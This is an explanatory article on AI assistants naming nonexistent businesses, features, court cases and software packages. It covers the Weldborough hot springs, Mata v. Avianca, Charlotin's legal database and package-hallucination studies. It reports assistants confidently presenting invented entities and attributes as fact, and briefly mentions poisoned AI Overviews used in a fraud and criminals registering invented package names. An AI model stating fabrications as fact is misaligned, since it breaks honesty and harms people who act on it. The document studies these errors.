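# Fabricated businesses, products, court cases and people in the recommendations of AI assistants

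## What a fabricated entity is, and how assistants come to name one

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and people increasingly ask them whom to see, where to eat and what to buy. The reply is usually a short list of names. Sometimes a person, business or product on the list does not exist. For example, no doctor by that name practices in the town, or the address given for a restaurant is a parking lot.

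An *entity* is a particular thing that can be named, such as a business, place, product, court case or person. A *fabricated entity* is one that an AI system names as real although nothing that exists matches the name and description.

In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested a commercial model with web search off and with it on, using questions like "What is the best primary care doctor in Denver? Name your top 3." The model produces its lists quite differently in the two settings.

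### The answer from memory

The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In the core of that training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a stretch of text (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. In the finished model, these numbers encode a great many patterns, some of which amount to facts, but there is no readable list of Denver doctors. Further training makes the model reply to questions, but it still produces each reply one word at a time.

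When the Denver question arrives with search off, the model computes a probability for every possible next word. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. "Dr." is a likely way to begin a line. A common American first name is likely to follow, then a surname, a typical name for a medical practice, and perhaps a street address. No step checks whether the person exists. If many pages in the training text connected a certain physician with Denver, that physician's surname may be probable enough to be picked. If hardly any did, the model produces a name that fits the general pattern of doctors' names, and the line reads just as smoothly. *Answering from memory* means producing an answer this way, using only what the model absorbed in training.

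Doctors are a hard case for this method because most of them are in the *long tail*, the many entities that are each rarely mentioned on the web. A large Denver hospital turns up in news stories, rankings and directories, while a family doctor a mile away may have only a page on the practice's website and a few directory entries. Theorists use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, to estimate how much a model has not learned.

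The model can also produce a reply that names nobody or states that the answer is not known, either of which counts as *abstention*. With search off, replies to Ibrahim and Zaki's doctor questions included at least one name 67% of the time.

### The same question with search on

When search is on, the software around the model sends queries to a search engine and adds text from the resulting pages to the model's input. The model still predicts words as before, but its input now contains the names of actual Denver doctors, which makes it much more likely to produce those names. Supplying a model with search results, documents or a database that it is meant to answer from is called *grounding*.

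Ibrahim and Zaki counted five to seven searches for each response. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent shopping questions to OpenAI's programming interface for software developers and recorded what came back at each stage. On average, the search returned about 37 web pages and the answer cited about three. Every cited page was among those returned. A user who opens all three links therefore sees only a small part of what the search found, and the data could not establish which of the returned pages had influenced the recommendation.

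It is also not always obvious which kind of answer a user has received. When the same researchers put their questions to the ordinary ChatGPT website without logging in, 79% of the replies showed at least one source. The rest showed none, which may mean that ChatGPT did not search or only that the page did not show that it had.

For the Denver type of question, search raised the share of recommended doctors whom Ibrahim and Zaki could find in Medicare's records for the right city from 11% to 64%. The doctors they could not find, 89% without search and 36% with it, were not necessarily invented.

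### Four different errors

Hallucination is the usual word for false output from a language model. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, applies it to plausible AI output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. That definition covers both a wrong opening hour and a nonexistent clinic, but catching each error requires looking in a different place. Four narrower terms, illustrated below with made-up examples, distinguish such cases.

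If an assistant recommends Dr. Elinor Vance of Larkmead Family Practice in Denver, and neither the doctor nor the practice exists, both are fabricated entities. A reader can check a name by looking for it in a list that should contain it, such as the state's list of licensed physicians. This can be tedious because one failed lookup does not prove that the doctor doesn't exist. She might be listed under an earlier surname.

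Now suppose that Dr. Vance does exist, but treats patients in Portland, Oregon. The assistant has produced a *misplaced entity*, a real entity that it puts in the wrong town, trade or role. A heart surgeon recommended as a family doctor is another example. Looking up only the name would seem to confirm the recommendation, so the checker has to compare the town and specialty too.

An *invented attribute* is a false detail, such as a price, an offer or an accusation, attached to a real entity. Suppose the Alder Street Clinic is a real clinic in Denver, and an assistant gives its correct address but falsely adds that new patients get a free first visit. Confirming that the clinic exists won't reveal the error. Registers of doctors and clinics don't record special offers, so the checker has to ask the clinic or find its price list. If the detail is an accusation of malpractice, the checker has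 to search court files and disciplinary records instead.

The remaining case is the *planted entity*, a false business or claim that someone else published and the assistant repeats. For example, somebody puts up a website with glowing reviews for a Denver clinic that does not exist, and an assistant with search on finds the site and passes on the name. The standard advice to click through to the source does not expose the fabrication, because the source does contain the name. The checker needs a second source that the website's owner does not control.

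Planted claims are not always malicious. In February 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with Google's search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were factual. Shao, who opens with this example, calls it a hallucination. But a human humorist made up the bees and the system repeated the satire as fact, so stopping the model from inventing things from memory would not have prevented the error.

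### Why an unmatched name may be real

To count fabricated entities, researchers need a *registry*, an authoritative list of what exists, such as a government roll of doctors or a shop's catalogue. The *match rate* is the share of recommended names found in the registry for the place asked about. If an assistant names three Denver doctors and the registry lists one of them in Denver, the match rate for that answer is one third.

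For doctors, Ibrahim and Zaki used Medicare's national file of clinicians and counted a name as matched only if the file listed it in the principal city of the metropolitan area. Many real providers can fail this test because they work in a suburb or go by a name that differs from the official one. The registry has no "UCLA Medical Center", for example, only "Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center", and the researchers needed a looser rule for hospitals to catch such cases. Other real providers fail because the registry leaves out their category. Several of the unmatched "nursing homes" were assisted-living brands, which Medicare's list of skilled-nursing facilities does not cover.

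For suburbs, Ibrahim and Zaki could check how much these cases matter. When they reran the comparison and accepted a practice anywhere in the metropolitan area, the match rate for doctors rose from 10.8% to 12.9% with search off, and from 63.9% to 67.8% with search on. The stricter location rule therefore missed some real doctors, but far too few to explain the low match rate with search off.

Misplaced doctors are a bigger complication. The researchers also looked up a sample of 100 unmatched doctor names from the run without search in the whole national file. They found 46% in another city and 54% nowhere. The 46% mixes misplaced doctors with fabricated ones who happen to share a real doctor's name, because American names repeat. When the researchers shuffled the first and last names that a different, openly downloadable model had recommended, 69% of the random combinations also belonged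 to somebody in the national file. If an assistant invents a John Smith in Denver, the existence of a real John Smith in Ohio does not make the error a misplaced doctor unless the practice or specialty also fits. A lookup by name therefore cannot separate the two groups.

An invented name may also happen to match a real clinician in the right city, and a check against the registry would then count the fabrication as a sound referral. A match rate can therefore be too high or too low, and its reliability depends on how carefully the researchers have checked both the matched and the unmatched names.

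The match rate also doesn't account for abstention. Imagine that 100 people each ask for three doctors. One assistant names 300 doctors, of whom 30 match. Another abstains for 90 people and names 30 doctors for the rest, and three of those doctors match. Both have a match rate of 10%, but the first gave 270 unmatched names and the second gave 27. Anyone comparing assistants needs to know how often each declined to answer.

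### How many people ask

In the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use in 2025, cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each of them has only one conversation a week, and if the 2% still holds, people make 24 million such requests every week. The true number is probably a good deal higher, since many users have more than one conversation. The 2% figure does not separate requests for a local doctor or shop from requests for a product such as a new phone.

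Newer data do not settle the matter. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI now classifies a million consumer messages a month by machine and groups them into seven broad topics. Product requests are not one of the seven, and the sample leaves out business accounts. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts one of the topics, seeking information, at one message in five, but that topic covers far more than recommendations. According to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal, 2026), OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, but has not explained how it made the comparison.

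Some estimates are much higher. Profound's *commercial conversations in chatgpt more than doubled in a year* estimates that 19.2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2026 were commercial. That is a vendor's own estimate, and its "commercial" category is apparently much broader than requests for a recommendation, so the difference between it and the 2% should not be read as growth.

### What different evidence can establish

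These usage figures don't show how often the answers are wrong, or why. To learn why, researchers need an experiment in which they change one thing and keep the rest the same. Ibrahim and Zaki did this by testing the same model on the same questions with search off and on, so the rise in the match rate is an effect of search. They have weaker evidence for why doctors fared so much worse than hospitals without search. They attribute the difference to the thin coverage of individual doctors on the web, but they did not measure that coverage, and they acknowledge that their design cannot confirm the explanation.

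Researchers can measure how often an error occurs with an audit, in which they send a system many prepared questions and check the answers. The rate they find applies to the system as they tested it. They often run audits through a programming interface because it is easier to control than a website, but the two can behave differently. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and its programming interface within a fraction of a second of each other, the two sets of displayed sources shared on average only 12% of their web domains.

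Reported incidents are better evidence of the consequences of fabrication than of its frequency. In each, someone asked for a recommendation, acted on the name they received, and found nothing there. People don't write to newspapers about recommendations that turned out to be real, so no number of incidents gives a rate. Often nobody can reproduce the answer either. In the same shopping study, two ChatGPT replies to one question shared on average about 18% of the products they named between them. That figure is a minimum, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, but a second person who asks the same question may well see other names. The record of an incident therefore depends heavily on whether someone kept a copy of the original answer.

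## Reported incidents of places, offers, products and people that did not exist

When a news outlet reports that AI sent someone to a nonexistent place, that person may not have used an AI assistant. In some of the best-known cases, an assistant answered the person's own question. In others, someone used AI to write an article that misled readers. An assistant with search on can also find a false page and repeat it. How the person was misled affects what could have prevented the harm. A warning label on ChatGPT, for instance, would not have reached someone who read about a nonexistent novel in a printed newspaper.

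### Articles written with AI

In July 2025 the travel company Tasmania Tours posted an article, "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026", that recommended "Weldborough Hot Springs" as a tranquil haven in the forest. Weldborough, a small town in northeast Tasmania about 110 kilometers from Launceston, has a hotel and a very cold river but no hot springs. According to Saueurs, in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, the list also included Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, which is real, and Liaweenee, where the temperature has fallen to −14.2°C. Liaweenee is a real place, so it looks misplaced on the list rather than fabricated like the Weldborough springs.

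Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel, told CNN that she began getting questions about the springs in September (Ralphs, 2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*). She got only a couple of calls at first, but later she was taking about five a day, and at least two or three people were turning up at the hotel. She also told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), which broke the story in January 2026, that a group of 24 drivers from the mainland had made a detour to see the springs.

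Published estimates of how many people went looking range from dozens, in The Grey Nomads' *More travellers are using AI to plan trips … but it's not foolproof!* (2026), to hundreds, in The New Daily (2026). Probert's remarks are the nearest thing to a count. Two or three visitors a day for four months would total 240 to 360, but the visits began slowly and she gave CNN no total. The 24 drivers alone are enough to support "dozens", while "hundreds" is a plausible extrapolation.

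The company's owner, Scott Hennessey, told the ABC that "our AI has messed up completely." A third party had used AI to produce the company's marketing material. Hennessey normally reviewed each post, but this one went up while he was out of the country. The company has since deleted it. The visitors lost some time and fuel. The company told CNN that the online hate and the damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying." *Incident 1409* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI failures, lists the AI system that wrote the article as unknown.

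Both CNN and Saueurs say the visitors came because of the article. If some of them instead heard about the springs from an assistant that had found the article online, the springs were a planted entity in their case.

In May 2025, King Features, which sells comics and articles to newspapers, supplied a summer supplement called "Heat Index" to the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*. Its AI-generated reading list recommended 15 books, of which only five exist, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). Most of the others paired a real author with an invented title and plot. The list credited Isabel Allende with a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams*, and Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, with a thriller about a programmer who discovers a conscious AI. Both books sound plausible for their supposed authors, which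 may help explain how the list got into print.

The freelance writer responsible, Marco Buscaglia, admitted to using AI when the technology site 404 Media broke the story in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. He had not checked the output. *Fictional fiction* (Bauder, 2025) reports that King Features fired him for breaking its policy against AI and that both newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions. Melissa Bell, who runs the Sun-Times's parent company, wrote in an apology published on May 29 that the paper had become "the poster child" for what could go wrong with AI, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The documented harms are the loss of Buscaglia's job and damage to the newspapers' reputations.

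A library catalog search would have shown that the books did not exist. The supposed authors could also say so, as Min Jin Lee did on X about a novel called *Nightshade Market*. Other inventions in the supplement took longer to surface. According to eWeek, The Atlantic later found fabricated quotations elsewhere in it, as well as fabricated experts, for whom no real person could issue a denial.

### Answers that an assistant gave directly

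In 2025 Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a guide in Peru, told the BBC that two tourists had shown him a screenshot describing the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in confident, vivid prose. No such canyon exists. ZME Science quotes Gongora Meza as saying that the name combines two places that have nothing to do with the description. The tourists had spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road, with no guide and no destination. The canyon probably came directly from an AI assistant, although the evidence is thinner than the story's fame suggests. Because parts of the name are real, a tourist who looked up only one of them might have been falsely reassured.

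The story has changed in the retelling. In Saueurs's version, the guide overhears the tourists and stops them from going on. In Which?'s *AI can help plan a cheaper holiday*, they hike into the Andes on a plan from ChatGPT. Saueurs mentions ChatGPT only in a different story, in which two travelers in Japan climbed a mountain to see the sunset and got stuck in the dark because ChatGPT had given them the wrong hours for the ropeway down. The ropeway is real, so this is an invented attribute. Retellings may have combined the two stories. Because the system hasn't been firmly identified, it isn't clear which company is responsible for the invented canyon.

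The case of Stefanina's, a pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, is better documented. On August 12, 2025, the restaurant asked its customers on Facebook not to use Google's AI to look up its specials. Google's AI Overviews had been showing offers the restaurant had never made, including a second pizza for $4 and a large pizza for the price of a small one, according to WSB-TV's *Restaurant is fighting fake deals generated by Google AI*. Some menu items were also wrong. Customers asked for the deals, and some yelled at the staff.

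Eva Gannon, whose family owns the restaurant, told the local station that broke the story that "we can't honor a Google AI special." Google did not respond to the station's messages, according to First Alert 4's *Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials* (2025). The offers are invented attributes. They took up staff time and lost the restaurant some goodwill, though nobody measured either. The trade magazine PMQ noted that the Facebook post also brought the restaurant some sympathy and publicity.

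Some of the coverage put the restaurant in the wrong state. Landymore's *Local Restaurant Exhausted as Google AI Keeps Telling Customers About Daily Specials* calls Stefanina's a Montana eatery, but the First Alert 4 report it cites begins "WENTZVILLE, Mo." (Missouri). The same mistake by an assistant would count as a misplaced entity.

None of these reports traces the pizza offers to a source. Google's system might have invented them, or it might have picked up another restaurant's deals. A similar mix-up happened in July 2026, when an AI Overview announced that Anna Mae's, a restaurant and bakery in Millbank, Ontario, would close for good at the end of the month. The system had confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois, according to CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’ when Google’s AI Overview mistakenly said it* (2026). PPC Land reports that the owner found out from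 someone else's screenshot. For customers in Ontario, the effect was the same as if the closing date had been invented, but a system that never made anything up could still produce this error if it matched businesses by name alone.

Two more false reports of closures followed that year. Over the summer, an AI Overview described the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, as permanently closed while it was open, according to Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed*. In early November, guests at Esin, a restaurant in Danville, California, started asking why it was closing. The false claim had come from Google's Gemini, and the owner had to arrange the correction himself, according to the Czech news site Novinky.cz's *AI asistent tvrdil, že restaurace končí. Majitel si nápravu sjednal sám*.

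The strongest evidence that an assistant itself produced the false statement comes from Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation users can play back and edit. Its co-developer Adrian Holovaty describes the case in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025). Holovaty checks the site's error logs to see which images the scanner handles badly. In the first half of 2025, the logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a rough way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters. Soundslice had never supported this format, and the screenshots puzzled Holovaty for weeks. Then he tried ChatGPT himself, and it told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played.

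The product was real, but the feature was invented. In this case the company had uploads from many separate users, and Holovaty had reproduced the answer. He considered putting up disclaimers, but the company built the feature instead and changed the wording on its site to tell people about it. This took some programming work that had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list for the year. He was glad to help users but uneasy about the reason, and asked whether a company should "really be developing features in response to misinformation."

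Soundslice now imports ASCII tablature, as ChatGPT said it did, and only Holovaty's account and copies of the old answers show that the statement was once false. Other programmers have since deliberately added features that AI invented. Steve Yegge, whom Willison quotes in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, kept adding the commands that AI agents wrongly guessed the tool Beads had, until nearly every guess worked. It is harder for a pizzeria to honor invented discounts, because every customer who claims one costs it money.

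### False pages that an assistant repeated

In December 2024, a Google search for "encanto 2" returned an AI Overview describing a sequel to Disney's film *Encanto*, with a plot, directors and a release date. No such film had been released. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, repeated the search and traced the release date to a fan website for imaginary sequels, which the answer linked to. The film is a planted entity, although the fans had labeled their work as fan fiction and did not mean to fool anyone.

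Some readers objected when Willison called the answer a hallucination, because people had made up the story, as with the April Fool's bees. Willison agreed but still faulted Google's system as a whole. Willison argued that people often search for sequels that don't exist, and that the system should account for sources that are not factual. That seems right, since a parent looking for the film is not helped by an accurate summary of a fictional page.

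In 2026, ProPublica's reporters were about to publish an investigation of the Texas businessman John Calce when they looked up another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to its website, the company had more than 850 employees and could store 28 million barrels of oil at six sites around the world. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes a flash of panic at the thought of having missed a multinational business. The website listed a chief executive, Sarah Jenkins, with more than 20 years' experience at major energy firms, and a chief technology officer, David Chen. The reporters could find no trace of either online.

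The names were so common that a failed search proved little, so the reporters searched for a vice president with a more distinctive name. The phone numbers listed online for the company matched those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an obstetrician's office. Elliott concluded that the company was a real legal entity with a fictional website, and that he had stumbled into an "AI-fueled feedback loop" that also involved unreliable answers from Google. The huge storage business is an invented attribute of a real company, and the executives are planted entities to the extent that Google's AI repeated them. The reporters lost some time and nearly doubted the profile of Calce they had spent weeks assembling from lawsuits, property records and corporate filings.

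The largest reported loss comes from an alleged fraud. According to the FBI, an Oregon man used "poisoned" AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. The man is real, but his football career was allegedly a planted claim. If so, looking him up on Google could have made a cautious woman trust him more, and an official team roster would have been a better check.

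### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database preserves early reports that might otherwise disappear. Readers can confirm from its copy of First Alert 4's article that Stefanina's is in Missouri, and its entry on Soundslice includes Holovaty's post. Researchers can also use the entries to learn what kinds of failure occur and design tests for them.

Counting the entries is much less useful. The entry for the Weldborough incident, created in March 2026, dates it to January 21, 2026, the day of the earliest known report, although the editors note that the events began around July 2025. A chart of incidents by month would show it about half a year late. The entry lists only one news report, from the ABC, despite later coverage by CNN and others, so the number of reports does not measure how much attention an incident received. If a case has the same causes, harms and AI system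 as an earlier incident, the database files it under that incident as a "variant," so ten pizzerias with the same complaint about Google might add very little to the total.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news automatically, which makes it faster but can also magnify a story. Its machine-written summary of the Humantay case, *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025), refers to tourists stranded in remote areas, but the guide described one pair he had talked to before they set off into the mountains. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

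### Cases that nobody reports

CNN's report on Weldborough quotes Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher, as saying that 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. That figure comes from separate research and covers errors of any kind, including a single wrong opening time, so it is not an estimate of how often assistants invent places.

It is just as hard to tell from these reports whether Google's systems were getting worse. Three of the false closures above date from the second half of 2026, but more people may have been seeing AI answers about local businesses by then, and editors who remembered the earlier cases may have been more willing to report a new one. Either change could increase the number of stories even if the share of wrong answers fell.

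Incidents also become known only when somebody is in a position to notice them. Probert's hotel was the obvious place to ask about the hot springs, Holovaty had error logs, and Gannon had customers at the counter demanding a discount. Even so, the Weldborough article was online for about six months before the ABC reported on it. A false report that a business has closed is harder to notice than a false discount, because customers who believe it stay away.

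Fabricated businesses are therefore likely to be underreported compared with invented attributes of real businesses, because only real businesses have owners and staff who can notice the error and complain. A patient who can't find the first doctor on an assistant's list will probably try the second, and has little reason to tell a newspaper.

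## Invented court cases and software packages, where fabrications are counted

Courts and software have the best counts of fabricated entities because fabrications there are easier to detect. When a lawyer cites an earlier decision, the other side has good reason to look it up, and so does the judge, who may have to follow it. Software is even simpler to check. Programmers build on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that other people publish under unique names in a public index. If a name isn't in the index, the command to install it fails.

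### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit. Mata's lawyers had trouble finding federal precedents through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. Their reply, filed on March 1, 2023, cited at least six decisions that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals ruling from 2018.

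Avianca's lawyers questioned whether the cases were real, and the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. On April 25 they submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. In *Order to Show Cause*, Judge Castel (2023) then told one of the lawyers to explain why the court should not punish him for citing nonexistent cases, submitting the copies and using a false notarization.

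On June 22 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. In the sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca*, he wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (Ambrogi, 2023) reports that Castel said the lawyers might have escaped sanctions if they had admitted early what they had done. Charlotin lists a few earlier decisions about fictitious citations, including one from Australia, but *Mata* was the first to become famous.

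The order also briefly put a fake case into Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, where a careful lawyer would check a citation. Castel had attached the *Varghese* opinion as an appendix, with a watermark warning against citing it. Both databases loaded its text and added links that led to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image. There is also a real case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, so a hurried search for "Varghese" alone could have seemed to confirm the fake one.

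### The latest count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It held 206 cases that July (MPR News, 2025). By late December it held about 712, roughly 90% of them decisions written in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

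The growth may have stopped. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall probably reflects the time it takes to find decisions. Robert's four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for the years before 2026. The database held only about 712 when 2025 ended, so more than 200 older decisions seem to have been added since. Recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way, and the third would match the first with only 86 more cases. At its present pace the fourth quarter would end lower still, at about 200, but it is also the least complete.

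If the fall in decisions is real, it has happened while lawyers' use of AI is rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer decisions despite more use would suggest that the tools invent cases less often or that people check their output more, unless courts have become less inclined to write about the problem.

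Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, produced the most detailed breakdown by analyzing the database's downloadable file on October 12, 2026. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

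A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has a similar imbalance. Of its 100 entries, 64% involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many people in each group use AI to prepare their filings.

The finding that small firms dominate has the same problem. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so their share would be high even if their lawyers were no more careless than others.

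The AI system responsible is even harder to identify, because only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries in Vaquill's analysis name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold specifically to lawyers.

### False quotations and sanctions

Invented citations were the most common error in the database up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent, and their share may be growing. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

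A false quotation from a real decision is an invented attribute, and it takes more work to catch than an invented case. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. That catches a nonexistent case in seconds, but someone has to read the decision to notice a made-up quotation from a real one.

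Vaquill found a professional sanction marked in 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries, about one in five. Another field records monetary amounts, which include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. In the 158 entries with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in an Oregon case where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them, which the court called a coverup.

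Judges have continued to treat candor as Castel did. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months and said much the same. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

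Even a direct warning does not always stop lawyers from citing invented cases. An Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence," according to a judge's opinion quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

### How a decision gets in, and what is missed

A fake citation enters Charlotin's count only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in more than a passing remark, and Charlotin finds the decision through tips, targeted searches or automated extraction. If the other side never checks, or the case settles before the judge writes anything, the fabrication is not counted.

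The database can also overcount. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. People also get citations wrong without AI.

Westlaw and Lexis provide a partial check on the American figures, because both now attach a warning to decisions that discuss suspected AI citations. UNC Law Library compared the three counts in early June 2026:

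| Count | Federal courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

The federal figures are close, but Charlotin's state figure is more than twice Westlaw's. Federal filings are all in one electronic system. Most American cases are in state courts, whose records are scattered, so all three counts probably miss the most there.

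Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found, but in 2026 he told Robert that the total was not large, all things considered. The total can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written citations that went unchallenged.

Scientific references give some idea of how many fabrications researchers can find when they check everything instead of waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. An invented reference is more likely to survive than an invented precedent because a paper's author rarely has an opponent who gains by exposing it.

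### Research tools that search real cases

After *Mata*, lawyers had reason to prefer tools that retrieve real decisions before answering, and companies advertised some of these tools as avoiding hallucinations or even as "hallucination-free." In *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 journal article, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested these claims by putting about 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4. The tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library.

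These rates include invented cases, but also answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support the claim. The dispute with the vendors centered on that definition. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the linked citations, which led to real documents. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy.

The tools have changed since then, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem remains. In a case the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies, though one case cannot show how often the problem occurs.

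Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, more recently tested whole briefs written by AI. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The decisions in these examples were real, which fits the Fifth Circuit's remark about subtler errors. But Harvey was measuring the quality of legal argument, so its results can't be used to tell how far the Stanford rates have fallen.

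### Invented package names

JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from an index called npm, Python programmers from PyPI and Rust programmers from crates.io. Researchers can find out which packages a model has invented by automatically checking hundreds of thousands of names against these indexes.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether each package the models recommended existed. At least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly downloadable models. The models produced 205,474 different invented names.

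The researchers took prompts that had led a model to invent a package name and repeated each one ten times. Of the invented names, 43% appeared in all ten replies and 39% never reappeared. This repetition is a security problem because criminals can register a name that models keep inventing.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tests a different situation, in which the user has already been misled. Its benchmark contains 270 programming requests that nobody can fulfill. Some ask for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others ask the model to use a package or feature that sounds real but does not exist. The right response is to point out the problem or offer something real instead. The benchmark also includes 91 similar requests that can be fulfilled, to catch models that refuse everything.

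Seventeen openly downloadable models received all the requests. Another AI model graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 138. On the impossible requests, the models produced ungrounded code 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they had plenty of room to be more cautious.

The models treated nonexistent npm packages as real most often, in 94% of replies. Even MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest overall error rate in the study, described a made-up package for cleaning web content as a Microsoft product and supplied the installation command. A programmer who believes the package comes from Microsoft has less reason to look it up.

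Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible algorithms, with an error rate of 32%, compared with 84% for the smallest models. Size helped less with plausible but nonexistent packages and features, where the error rate was 61% for larger models and 88% for the smallest. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model made this kind of error 79% of the time, and the larger one 80%. MiniMax-M3 did better than other large models, at 31%.

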